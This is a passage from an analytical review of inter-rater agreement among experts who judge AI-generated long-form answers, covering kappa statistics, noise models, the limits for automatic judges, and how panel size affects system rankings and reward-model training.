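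The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but they marked the criterion as met 77% of the time. Two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases, so kappa is only about 0.37. When one physician said that a response did not meet the criterion, a second physician agreed only about half the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas also quote a range of 55 to 75% from the original HealthBench paper for agreement between physicians. This range probably refers to macro F1, which gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. It does not fit the share of identical labels, since physicians split on only 19 to 30% of cases in each of the seven groups of criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas report macro F1 values of 0.57 to 0.73, and the overall rates above imply about 0.68.

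Disagreement varied somewhat with the type of criterion. Physicians disagreed most often, in 30.0% of cases, about whether a response had asked for the context it needed, and least often, in 19.2%, about whether it had expressed the right degree of uncertainty. The high rate for context fits the hypothesis of Bologna and colleagues, since failing to ask is an omission, but the low rate for uncertainty does not, since physicians cannot look up how uncertain a response should be. Both rates are raw, so they also depend on how often responses met each criterion.

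The criterion affects how often physicians split more than Borgohain and Mariathas conclude. They say it hardly matters because it explains only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split, but even large differences in rates explain little of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome. A share of 3.9% corresponds to a standard deviation of about eight percentage points between criteria, so physicians would split on about 14% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation below the average and 31% for one that is one standard deviation above it.

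Their main result is that 81.8% of the variation in labels comes from the individual case rather than from the criterion or the physician. They interpret this as disagreement, but their model does not separate disagreement from differences in response quality. When two physicians agree that one response fails a criterion and another meets it, that difference also counts toward the 81.8%. With a kappa of about 0.37, disagreement still accounts for a little over 60% of the variation. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall account for only 2.4%.

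Disagreement depended partly on the question. A separate panel of physicians had labeled each conversation according to whether it was uncertain, and why. The physicians judging the responses disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. They disagreed on 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain, so they could agree on how a response should handle an open medical question. Missing context probably leads to disagreement because each physician imagines a different patient. For example, suggesting rest and fluids for a headache is adequate for a healthy student but not for someone who takes blood thinners. However, the type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

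*InclusionMed* (2026) describes a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on questions from clinicians. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each case, whereas the 34 criteria above apply to many conversations. More specific criteria leave the grader less to decide, which could raise agreement without making physicians more likely to notice the same flaws unprompted.

### Omissions with and without a list

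*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), another medical study, tested systems that look up documents before they answer, and its experts agreed more on omissions than on factual errors. Pairs of medical experts judged the factuality of 972 statements with an alpha of 0.51. They judged completeness on 328 response-statement pairs with an alpha of 0.74. The 95% intervals, 0.37 to 0.64 and 0.67 to 0.81, do not overlap.

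This shows that omissions are not always harder to agree on. The experts probably found them easier here because they only had to check whether the response covered a given statement, rather than think of what was missing. Judgments of factuality had no equally definite reference, and the researchers note that they can vary with a clinician's knowledge and experience. The annotators of *DRBench Pro*, who also worked from a list, agreed even more closely.

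Suppose an answer about a drug leaves out six possible warnings, and two physicians each consider three of them essential. If their choices are unrelated, they will have an average of 1.5 warnings in common and will name the same three only one time in 20, even though both can see that all six are missing. With a list of required warnings, they would probably agree on every item, but the disagreement about which warnings are essential would have moved to the people who write the list.

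Bologna and colleagues distinguish between located errors and omissions, but agreement also depends on whether experts have a specific standard to judge against. They agree more when they can compare a specific piece of text with a source document, a required statement or a well-established fact. This is often possible for located errors, but for omissions it is possible only after someone has decided what the answer should contain.

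Experts agree least on properties with no such standard. In *MATRI* (2026), three experts rated answers from a maternal health assistant. Their weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, was 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for how well the answer suited local conditions, and 0.14 for communication quality. These values are rough because each pair of experts rated at most 39 of the same answers.

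In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated summaries of health data. The intraclass correlation was 0.65 for relevance and −0.09 for whether the reasoning was justifiable. These figures are for the average of the four physicians' ratings, which is more reliable than a single physician's rating, and the 0.65 corresponds to about 0.32 for one physician. The researchers attribute the negative value to each physician having a personal threshold for what counts as justifiable.

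The table below groups the results by type of flaw. The coefficients differ, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

| Flaw or criterion | What raters judged | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Single sentences, with very few errors | 0.90 and 0.88 (Randolph's kappa) | Bologna and colleagues |
| Factual error | Whole answers | 0.74 (Randolph's kappa) | Bologna and colleagues |
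| Factual error | Clauses with planted errors, source provided | 0.63 to 0.71 (Fleiss' kappa) | Krishna and colleagues |
| Factual error | Whole answers, many of them wrong | 0.56 to 0.66 (Cohen's kappa) | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* |
| Factual error | Single statements | 0.51 (alpha) | *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* |
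| Factual error | Whole answers | 0.45 (weighted kappa) | *MATRI* |
| Omission | Which of two answers is more complete | 0.70 to 0.92 (coefficient not stated) | Sachdeva and colleagues |
| Omission | A response and a given statement | 0.74 (alpha) | *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* |
| Missing warning of risks | Whole answers, no list | 0.24 (Randolph's kappa) | Bologna and colleagues |
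| Missing warning of risks | Single sentences | 0.43 and 0.27 (Randolph's kappa) | Bologna and colleagues |
| Poor fit to the question | Whole answers | 0.71 (Randolph's kappa) | Bologna and colleagues |
| Poor fit to the question | Single sentences | 0.32 and 0.29 (Randolph's kappa) | Bologna and colleagues |
| Poor communication | Whole answers | 0.14 (weighted kappa) | *MATRI* |
| Mixed medical criteria | Whether a response meets a stated criterion | About 0.37 (kappa, calculated from the overall rates) | Borgohain and Mariathas |
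| Overall preference, for comparison | Which of two answers is better | 0.01 to 0.59, average 0.36 (alpha) | Sachdeva and colleagues |

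## Noise, missed errors and different uses of the scale

Two experts can choose different answers because they weigh the same flaws differently, but experts with identical priorities can also disagree. One may have been careless or missed an error. They may have pictured different readers, or one may have graded an omission as minor while the other graded the same omission as serious. These causes are hard to tell apart from a record of which answer each expert chose.

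### How much disagreement noise can produce

Suppose one answer is better than another by an amount d, and each expert perceives that difference plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An expert chooses the better answer when the perceived difference is above zero. This happens with probability p = Φ(d), the share of the standard normal distribution below d. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

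| True difference | One expert picks the better answer | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% |

These experts all have the same values, yet they agree on the closest pairs only slightly more often than they would by chance. Noise could therefore explain why Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed less on the two best systems than on a strong and a weak one, if that gap is real. A true difference of about 1.15 in every pair would also reproduce the 78% agreement among Xu and colleagues' experts. This match is not evidence that noise was the cause, because a model with one adjustable number can match any single agreement rate above 50%. But the rate alone is no reason to assume that the experts valued different things.

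A researcher can separate noise from stable priorities by having the same expert judge the same pair again. If all the variation is fresh noise, experts will repeat their own choices no more often than they match a colleague's. The result changes if half of the variance comes from a personal leaning that stays the same each time the expert judges the pair. For a true difference of 1, two experts still agree 73% of the time, but each repeats his or her own choice 81% of the time. Patterns across many pairs can reveal a broad leaning, such as a taste for long answers, without repeats. But an expert's settled view of one particular pair cannot be distinguished from noise unless the expert judges that pair again.

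### How often people repeat their own choices

Researchers rarely ask annotators to judge the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out how long annotators waited between judgments. In most of the others, annotators gave both judgments in the same session, so they may have remembered their first answer.

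In their own experiment, the researchers had 16 crowd workers label 50 short texts for each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and label them again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another worker's 66.7% of the time, so they contradicted themselves about three quarters as often as they contradicted each other. Both rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary texts, because the researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

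Abercrombie and colleagues suggest interpreting the two rates together. If people agree with themselves but not with each other, they probably hold different views. If they do neither, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. To test this, two researchers labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the labels had no detectable relationship to the agreement rates. The scheme may still be sound, because the two researchers agreed little on the labels, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47.

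*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied a task closer to long-form question answering. People compared two replies to a question from their own ChatGPT history, and one of the replies drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged a total of 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The noise model predicts this pattern, although with so few pairs a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six.

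These participants judged replies to their own questions, so differences in values between people cannot explain why they changed their minds. If experts were equally inconsistent, two experts with identical priorities would agree only about 68% of the time. Experts may well be more consistent, since those in Xu and colleagues' study spent 15 to 30 minutes on a question and had to defend their choice. When the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study rated a few whole answers a second time, their ratings were consistent on correctness but not on risks.

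An overall judgment might also be noisier than a judgment of one property, but there is little evidence on this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and later rated some pairs again in reversed order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. These differences are far too small to separate from chance, and the annotators were rating similarity rather than quality.

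Some disagreement is clearly more than noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to split the variation in a set of labels into parts due to the item, the annotator and the pairing of annotators. In its case study, much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual annotators, and certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. Random error would not produce these patterns. It is unknown whether the same is true of experts comparing long answers, because nobody appears to have published repeated expert choices on the same pairs of answers.

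### Errors that one expert misses

Suppose the better written of two answers contains a serious false statement, and experts prefer that answer unless they notice the error. If each expert has a 70% chance of noticing, two experts will choose differently 42% of the time, even though they would agree if someone pointed the error out. If the chance is only 10%, they will choose differently 18% of the time, the same as if it were 90%. High agreement can therefore mean that nearly everyone saw the error or that nearly everyone missed it.

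In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three researchers in communication science and technology evaluated replies from four chatbots over three rounds. In the last round, their task was to report errors. One prompt asked about a UNESCO charter on AI education that does not exist. The reply from Google's Gemini correctly stated this but then listed changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected. Specialists in education policy might have noticed the error, just as experts who judge questions on their own research probably notice errors that a colleague from a neighboring field would miss.

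Asking the same person to judge an answer again will often fail to expose an error they missed. An expert who does not know that blood thinners leave existing clots in place will accept the claim that these drugs dissolve clots both times, and the repeated mistake will look like a stable priority. A better test is to show each expert the other's objections and ask both to judge again.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) took a similar approach to a much shorter task, in which people label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained their labels, then checked their own explanations and their colleagues'. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after the researchers dropped labels that annotators rejected in their own work, and 0.69 after they dropped those that colleagues rejected. Removing disputed labels is bound to raise agreement, so the last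 value is little evidence of how people would label new items. The first step is more informative, because it removed labels that the annotators who gave them no longer defended.

Self-checking also had limits. For 92 of 153 "neutral" labels, only colleagues' combined objections led to a rejection. If experts judging long answers behave similarly, asking each one to reread an answer would remove some oversights but leave many that a colleague could catch.

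### The same fault, graded differently

Experts can also notice the same fault and disagree about how bad it is. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied this with eight crowd workers, who judged answers to questions about news articles. Language models wrote most of the answers and two human experts wrote the rest. Five workers rated each answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information from the article, and explained their ratings. This produced about 12,500 judgments.

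The workers often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.33 even when the researchers reduced the scale to "complete" and "not complete". But an independent judge who read 80 explanations from each worker agreed with 87% of them.

One question was about how long it would take to find out whether some newly discovered planets could support life. The model's answer included a launch date for a space telescope, but the date was not in the article. Two workers pointed this out in exactly the same words, yet one rated the answer as missing some information and the other as missing all of it. A third worker also pointed out the unsupported sentence but rated the answer as complete. The scale measured missing information, so workers had no obvious way to use it to rate an answer whose fault was something the model had added.

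Workers also differed in how strict they were. One worker rated 69% of one model's answers as complete, while two others rated 43% and 48% as complete. They did not all rate the same answers, so differences between the answers may explain some of this gap.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried to correct for such differences by giving a language model each worker's rating and explanation and having it assign a score from 0 to 100. Ratings from two workers with the same complaint should then get similar scores, even if the workers picked different labels. The researchers at first reported that this raised the correlation between pairs of workers by an average of 0.2 (Kendall's tau) on questions where workers found an answer incomplete. When they later added a rubric with fixed deductions, the correlation between workers over all answers stayed about the same.

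Three experts also used that rubric to convert 145 of the ratings by hand. Their scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.62 for answers rated as missing minor information, but only at 0.16 to 0.25 for answers rated as missing major information. Correlations within a single category tend to be low because the scores cover a narrow range. Even so, experts who read the same complaint and used the same rubric differed about how serious a major omission was.

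A rater who is stricter or more lenient than others lowers agreement on scores, but will still choose the same answer from a pair if the difference shifts both scores equally. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), one of four raters gave higher scores than the others on one scale, averaging 2.47 against 2.09 to 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between this rater and the others, and 0.91 to 0.95 among the other three.

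When evaluators choose between two answers, grading one fault more harshly can reverse the choice, because often only one of the answers has that fault. In *Plausibility as Failure*, three evaluators rated the relevance of a travel plan for reaching a meeting by train. One objected that it gave no train schedule and gave it the lowest score. Another made nearly the same objection but gave it the middle score. The third gave it the highest score without comment, and may have missed the omission or thought it harmless. The scores alone would not show that the first two had found the same fault.

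### Different readers in mind

An expert who judges whether an answer is clear or complete has to imagine a reader. In the loudspeaker example, one expert might picture a curious layperson and prefer the ocean answer, while another pictures a physics student and prefers the microphone answer. Both may hold the same view of what each reader needs, in which case they would agree once they knew who was asking. Knowing this would not be enough if they disagreed about how much accuracy matters for that reader.

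A similar effect occurs when people judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label with very different explanations in about 13% of the data. Annotators who chose the same label sometimes assumed that the text was answering different questions.

Oliveira and colleagues also found that evaluators can give a longer answer the same score for different reasons. One chatbot said that no law forbids AI in public schools and mentioned an existing Portuguese measure. All three evaluators gave the reply the same score, but one thought it was out of date, another incomplete, and the third off topic. How complete a reply has to be depends on what the reader wants to know. Another evaluator faulted a reply for naming only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics when there had been several,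 though the question had asked for one.

That evaluator may have been picturing a reader who wanted a fuller account, but this is a guess because the study collected no data on imagined readers. Researchers could test it directly by telling half of the experts who the reader is and comparing agreement within each half. Xu and colleagues did not vary the reader. Hwang and colleagues asked experts for their personal preferences, so each expert was the reader. Imagined readers are therefore a more likely source of disagreement about ELI5 answers than about research reports, where the experts' own needs may differ.

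### When an overall judgment is more reliable than its parts

All of these explanations accept that experts often disagree about which answer is better. There is also a statistical objection to the idea that they must disagree more about the whole than about its parts. An overall judgment combines several impressions, and their errors may partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings that each have reliability r:

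reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from error. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of five such ratings a reliability of 2 / 2.6, or 0.77.

Researchers mostly use the formula to work out how many raters they need. It applies to several criteria that one expert judges only if the criteria all reflect the same underlying quality and their errors are independent. If five criteria are unrelated, their average has a reliability of 0.40, the same as each one alone. If their true values correlate at 0.5, the average has a reliability of 0.67. The gain also shrinks if the expert's first impression affects every criterion, because the errors are then correlated.

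Two papers on essay scoring can be compared. In *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024), trained undergraduates scored 1,006 persuasive essays by learners of English, with two raters per essay. They scored ten traits, such as organization and vocabulary, and then overall quality. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyzes scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 30 Korean essays, six by school students and 24 by language models.

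In a third study, *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated the written advice that a chatbot and other clinicians gave in answer to questions about diabetes.

| Texts | Overall or total score | Single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| English learners' essays (alpha) | 0.755 | 0.602 to 0.668 |
| Korean essays (intraclass correlation, one rater) | 0.605 | 0.091 to 0.185 for natural phrasing and two creativity criteria |
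| Advice on diabetes (intraclass correlation, one rater) | 0.272 | 0.087 for clinical accuracy, up to 0.324 for empathy and actionability |

In the English essays, raters agreed more on overall quality than on any single trait, partly because they disagreed about how to define the traits. For example, they disagreed about whether an essay with a clear but unstated thesis deserved a high score for thesis clarity. Their scores for thesis clarity differed by more than half a point on 21% of essays, compared with 5% for overall quality. Half points also caused disagreement, because some raters gave 3 to an essay that fell just short of a 3 and others gave 2.5. Bologna and colleagues similarly found that the finer grades on their five-point scale added variability without adding value.

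Averaging alone does not explain the result for overall quality. The correlations Li and Ng report between final trait scores average 0.45. If errors were independent, a plain average of ten traits with these correlations would have a reliability of roughly 0.9. The actual agreement was well below this, at 0.755. Raters may have let first impressions affect several traits at once, weighted the traits differently, or added new errors when they chose the final score.

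The Korean total is the sum of 16 criteria with fixed maximum points, not an overall verdict, so readers could not weight the criteria differently. Much of the agreement on the total also comes from one large difference, since all three readers gave each model's essays a higher average total than the students' essays, but they ranked the four models differently. On natural Korean phrasing, one reader scored every model above the students and another scored every model below them, yet both gave the models higher totals.

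In that study, organization, which combines two of the criteria, had a reliability of 0.621, higher than the total's 0.605 for one reader. Averaging the scores of three readers raised the total's reliability to 0.821, as the formula predicts.

The diabetes study is the closest of the three to long-form question answering, and agreement there was by far the lowest. Raters agreed on overall quality much more than on clinical accuracy, but slightly less than on empathy and actionability. Agreement on clinical accuracy may have been so low because few of the answers were inaccurate. For overall quality, agreement was 0.272 across all answers, but only 0.154 among the chatbot's answers and 0.045 among the clinicians'. The raters seem to have agreed mainly on whether the chatbot or the clinicians gave better answers, and much less on how answers from the same source compared. Averaging three raters'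 scores still raised the figure for all answers from 0.272 to 0.529.

### Scoring an essay and choosing between two answers

Essay raters compare one text with written descriptions of each score. Li and Ng trained their raters, and the rubric for overall quality described the mix of support, organization and language that earned each score, so the raters shared a rule for combining these traits. Experts who choose between two answers usually have to decide for themselves how much a clear explanation makes up for a missing point.

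A choice between two texts also depends on how much they differ in quality, and the difference may be small even when both are far from average. If two raters' scores are continuous, normally distributed and correlated at r, the probability that they agree on which of two randomly chosen texts is better is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For the English essays, an r of 0.755 gives 77%, almost the same as the 78% agreement among Xu and colleagues' experts, who had no training or rubric. If the true differences between paired texts were typically half as large as between random ones, the raters would agree only 64% of the time. A high coefficient for essay scores therefore does not mean that the same raters would agree on which of two good answers to one question is better.

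The two tasks also require different knowledge. A trained reader can judge an essay's organization or grammar from the text alone, but often has to know the subject to recognize a false explanation. None of Li and Ng's ten traits covers whether an essay's claims are true, so a rater could miss a false statement without it affecting any of the scores. When a rater chooses between two answers of similar quality, missing a false statement can change which one they choose.

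## What expert disagreement does to rankings and automatic judges

Researchers who train or test an automatic judge on expert choices usually want one label per pair of answers. When the experts split, most researchers keep the majority's choice and drop the rest. Disagreement limits how often a judge can match the experts, but this limit is usually higher than the rate at which experts agree with each other. Many researchers treat the two as equal because they assume that no judge can match experts more often than experts match each other.

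### Rubrics learned from 5,651 comparisons

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained a language model to write a rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each research question. A second model scored each report from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the report with the higher weighted average won. The main training signal was +1 when the report that most experts preferred won, and −1 otherwise.

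The preferences came from 16 people with at least a master's degree. Their degrees did not have to be in the field of the question, but they could pass on pairs outside their expertise. Three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports. They could not declare a tie, and the guidelines suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes per pair.

The researchers made agreement harder by removing reports with obvious factual errors or disorganized citations and keeping only the two best for each question, but they made it easier by training the experts toward a shared standard. Each expert first had to match at least 80% of the researchers' labels on 20 practice pairs. If different criteria favored different reports, the guidelines gave priority to how well a report answered the question, then to usefulness, completeness and coherence.

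Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Answers were randomly placed on the left or right, so chance agreement was about 50%, and these kappas correspond to agreement of about 75% in law and 67% in the arts. Lv and colleagues plausibly attribute these differences to how verifiable each topic is.

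All three experts chose the same report for 57.8% of pairs, so they split on about 42%. The researchers write that experts disagree on roughly 29% of the pairs, but that figure is how often two experts disagree with each other. (With three votes per pair, 71.4% agreement between two experts would mean that all three agree on 57.1% of pairs, and the paper does not explain the small discrepancy.)

On the test pairs, the best rubric writer picked the report the majority preferred 65.68% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 574 pairs, which would mean 377 correct choices and a 95% interval of about 62% to 70%. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training reached 60.80%. Lv and colleagues call 71.4% "a practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels, and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than from the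 model.

### The best a judge could do

Suppose a share m of all qualified experts would pick the more popular report in a pair, so m is between 0.5 and 1. As in the noise model, two random experts agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². A judge that always picks the more popular report agrees with a random expert with probability m. If experts split 60 to 40, two of them agree 52% of the time, but the judge agrees with one of them 60% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because a second expert would sometimes pick the less popular report.

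The division varies from pair to pair, so an agreement rate for a whole dataset gives only a range for the ceiling. Let d be m − 0.5, the distance from an even split. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average agreement equals 0.5 plus twice the average of d². With 71.4% agreement, the average of d² is 0.107.
2. The judge's ceiling equals 0.5 plus the average of d.
3. The average of d cannot exceed the square root of the average of d², which is 0.327. The ceiling is therefore at most 82.7%.
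4. Since d is never more than 0.5, d is always at least 2d², so its average is at least 0.214. The ceiling is therefore at least 71.4%.

Lv and colleagues tested their model against the majority of three experts, which is easier to predict than a single expert's choice. If a share m of experts prefers the more popular report, a majority of three will choose it with probability m²(3 − 2m), or 65% when opinion is split 60–40. The table shows three ways opinion could divide and still produce almost the same agreement.

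| How experts divide | Two experts agree | Best judge against one expert | Best judge against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous on 43% of pairs, evenly split on 57% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 95 to 5 on half of the pairs, 60 to 40 on the other half | 71.3% | 77.5% | 82.0% |
| 82.7 to 17.3 on every pair | 71.4% | 82.7% | 92.1% |

So 71.4% is the ceiling only in the extreme case where every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss. Ambiguity would then account for about 83% of the model's errors, compared with about half in the middle row and 23% in the bottom row. The data do not show which case is closest to the truth, so they do not support the conclusion that most errors come from ambiguous pairs.

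More pairs with three votes each would not settle this. The chance that three experts are unanimous is 0.25 + 3d², so it depends on the same average as pairwise agreement and adds no information. A fourth vote on each pair would help, because four experts would be unanimous on 50.0% of pairs in the top row and 46.9% in the bottom row. With more than 5,000 pairs, a difference of that size would be easy to detect.

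The fairest human comparison for the model is a fourth expert trying to match the majority of the other three. By the same reasoning, that expert would succeed between 71.4% and 77.5% of the time. The model's 65.68% is below the level of even an ordinary expert.

These results assume that there are only two options and that the experts are interchangeable, meaning that each vote on a pair is an independent draw from the same population. They also assume that the judge gives one verdict per pair without being told whose choice it has to match. A judge given this information could do better. Suppose half of the experts always choose the better-cited report, the other half always choose the clearer one, and these are never the same report. Two random experts would then agree half the time, but a judge that was also told each expert's priority could match every expert's choice.

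The ceiling also applies to a model that always picks the report most experts would choose. A real model may be unable to predict that choice from the text of the two reports.

### Judges that exceed the agreement between experts

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the supposed limit with simulations. Two artificial annotators labeled items with a lot of random error, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35. When two labels are equally common, the highest possible kappa for a judge lies between the annotators' kappa with each other and its square root, by the derivation above. Here that range is 0.16 to 0.40. The model came close to the top of it because it had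 access to everything that influenced the annotators apart from chance.

The model still beat the annotators in many simulations where one annotator was more inclined than the other to give a positive label. It could fall short when the researchers withheld a variable that influenced the annotators' choices. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, across six papers, whose performance exceeded the agreement between annotators. They find that agreement and model performance rise together, so low agreement is a reason to expect a weaker model, but it does not set a strict limit.

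In *DeepResearch Bench*, an automatic judge of research reports also agreed with experts more often (71.33% of comparisons) than the experts agreed with each other (68.44%). The percentages for the judge and its variants fit 900 comparisons with single experts, rather than 300 with a majority. If so, the judge was ahead by only 26 comparisons out of 900, which could be chance. Even a real lead would be unsurprising, because when experts agree with each other on 68.44% of two-way choices, a judge could match them on up to 80%.

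*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests reports that combine text and images, has a larger gap. Its judge matched the majority of three experts on 73.5% of pairs, while agreement between experts was 69.8%. But these figures measure agreement with different things. If 69.8% is the rate at which two experts agree, a fourth expert would match the majority of the other three between 69.8% and 75.8% of the time. The judge's 73.5% is within that range, so the judge may be no better than another expert.

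### Why a ranking can be sound when single verdicts are not

Suppose experts prefer system A to system B in 60 of 100 independent votes, each on a different question. If the systems were equally good, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points, so 60% is two standard errors above an even split. This is reasonable evidence that experts generally prefer A.

Individual votes remain unreliable. If experts favor A's report 60 to 40 on every pair, a single vote goes against A 40% of the time, and the majority of three votes does so 35% of the time. Yet A would win more than half of 100 votes about 97% of the time, because random variation between votes partly averages out.

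The same averaging can make a weak judge look excellent. In *DeepResearch Bench*, a language model scoring reports with a plain prompt matched the experts on only 58.89% of comparisons, not far above chance. But its average scores for the four systems had a correlation of 0.989 with the experts' averages, almost as high as the full judge's 0.995. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench*, a judge with a plain prompt matched the majority on 61.2% of pairs, and its system averages had a correlation of 0.93 with the experts'.

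With only four systems, one or two clear leaders are enough to produce a very high correlation. Hwang and colleagues compared six systems and also found that their judge was better at ranking systems than at ranking single reports.

### A few experts with fixed priorities

Averaging works only if the votes are independent. Suppose system A's reports always have better citations, system B's are always clearer, and experts in general are evenly divided over which matters more. A researcher hires five experts, each of whom always follows the same priority. At least three of the five will favor the same system, so that system will win at least 60% of the votes however many questions they judge. After 1,000 votes, the usual formula would put a 60% share more than six standard errors from an even split, but a new panel of five could just as easily favor the other system.

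Real experts are less rigid. Suppose that experts prefer system A in 60% of pairs on average, but that this rate varies from one expert to another with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The correlation between two votes by the same expert is then 0.15² / (0.60 × 0.40), or about 0.094. If each expert casts n votes, the total is worth

independent votes = total votes / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

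| Panel | Total votes | Worth in independent votes | Standard error | Distance of 60% from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 experts, 1 vote each | 100 | 100 | 4.9 points | 2.0 standard errors |
| 5 experts, 20 votes each | 100 | 36 | 8.2 points | 1.2 standard errors |
| 5 experts, 1,000 votes each | 5,000 | 53 | 6.7 points | 1.5 standard errors |

The votes of these five experts are never equivalent to more than about 53 independent votes, no matter how many pairs they judge. Reducing the uncertainty about what experts in general prefer requires more experts, because additional questions only reduce the uncertainty about what these five prefer.

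Panels in this field vary widely in size. Hwang and colleagues' five experts ranked reports for an average of 80 questions each. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a ranking based on the votes of 17 students and industry researchers. The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a strength and calculates its chance of beating another system from the difference between their strengths. In its standard form, the model treats all votes as independent, including those from the same person. The 16 experts in Lv and colleagues' study made about 1,060 choices each, so the rubric writer learned only those 16 people's preferences, though in detail. *DeepResearch Bench* did the most to limit each person's influence, by giving each annotator at most three tasks.

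Researchers can check how serious the problem is in their own data by calculating each system's win rate for each expert. If a system's win rate varies between experts by more than chance would produce, the standard error should account for the number of experts.

Panels of automatic judges have the same weakness. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models are worth about two independent votes because their errors are correlated. Substituting the nine models for one expert's votes in the formula above gives an average correlation of about 0.44.

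Experts with fixed but different priorities can also produce votes that fit no consistent ranking. If one expert ranks three systems A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A Bradley-Terry model would give all three systems the same strength, as it would if the experts had seen no difference between them.

### Vote shares as labels

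A majority label is the same whether the experts voted three to none or two to one. In Lv and colleagues' training, the model that wrote the rubrics received the same reward for matching the majority in either case. If it had received the average reward across the three experts, matching the majority would have earned 1 on a unanimous pair and one third on a split one. Researchers call labels that record the split *soft* and labels that name only a winner *hard*.

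*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels. When annotators systematically disagree, it argues, the distribution of their votes is a better training target than any one vote. But a share based on three votes is imprecise. If experts divide 60 to 40 on a pair, three of them will be unanimous 28% of the time. These errors partly average out over thousands of pairs, but the share for any one pair is a poor measure of how divided experts are.

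The most detailed experiment on preferences is in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used two collections of language model replies, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several annotators, not necessarily experts in the subject, had judged each pair of replies. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers trained reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models to write high-scoring ones. They then tested how often each reward model favored the reply that annotators preferred, and how well it identified pairs that divided annotators.

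The second result is an AUROC, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Training on MultiPref | Favors the preferred reply | Identifies divided pairs (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| One score per reply, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 |
| One score per reply, every annotator's label | 64.8% | 0.438 |
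| A mean and a variance per reply, distribution of labels | 66.4% | 0.615 |

Keeping every label was not enough by itself to identify divided pairs. A model that gives each reply a single score can show division only by scoring two replies almost equally, and these models did so no more often on divided pairs than on others. The model that also predicted a variance identified divided pairs better without losing accuracy, though its AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. On HelpSteer2, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.482 to 0.582, and a model that predicted the full distribution of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, with slightly lower accuracy.

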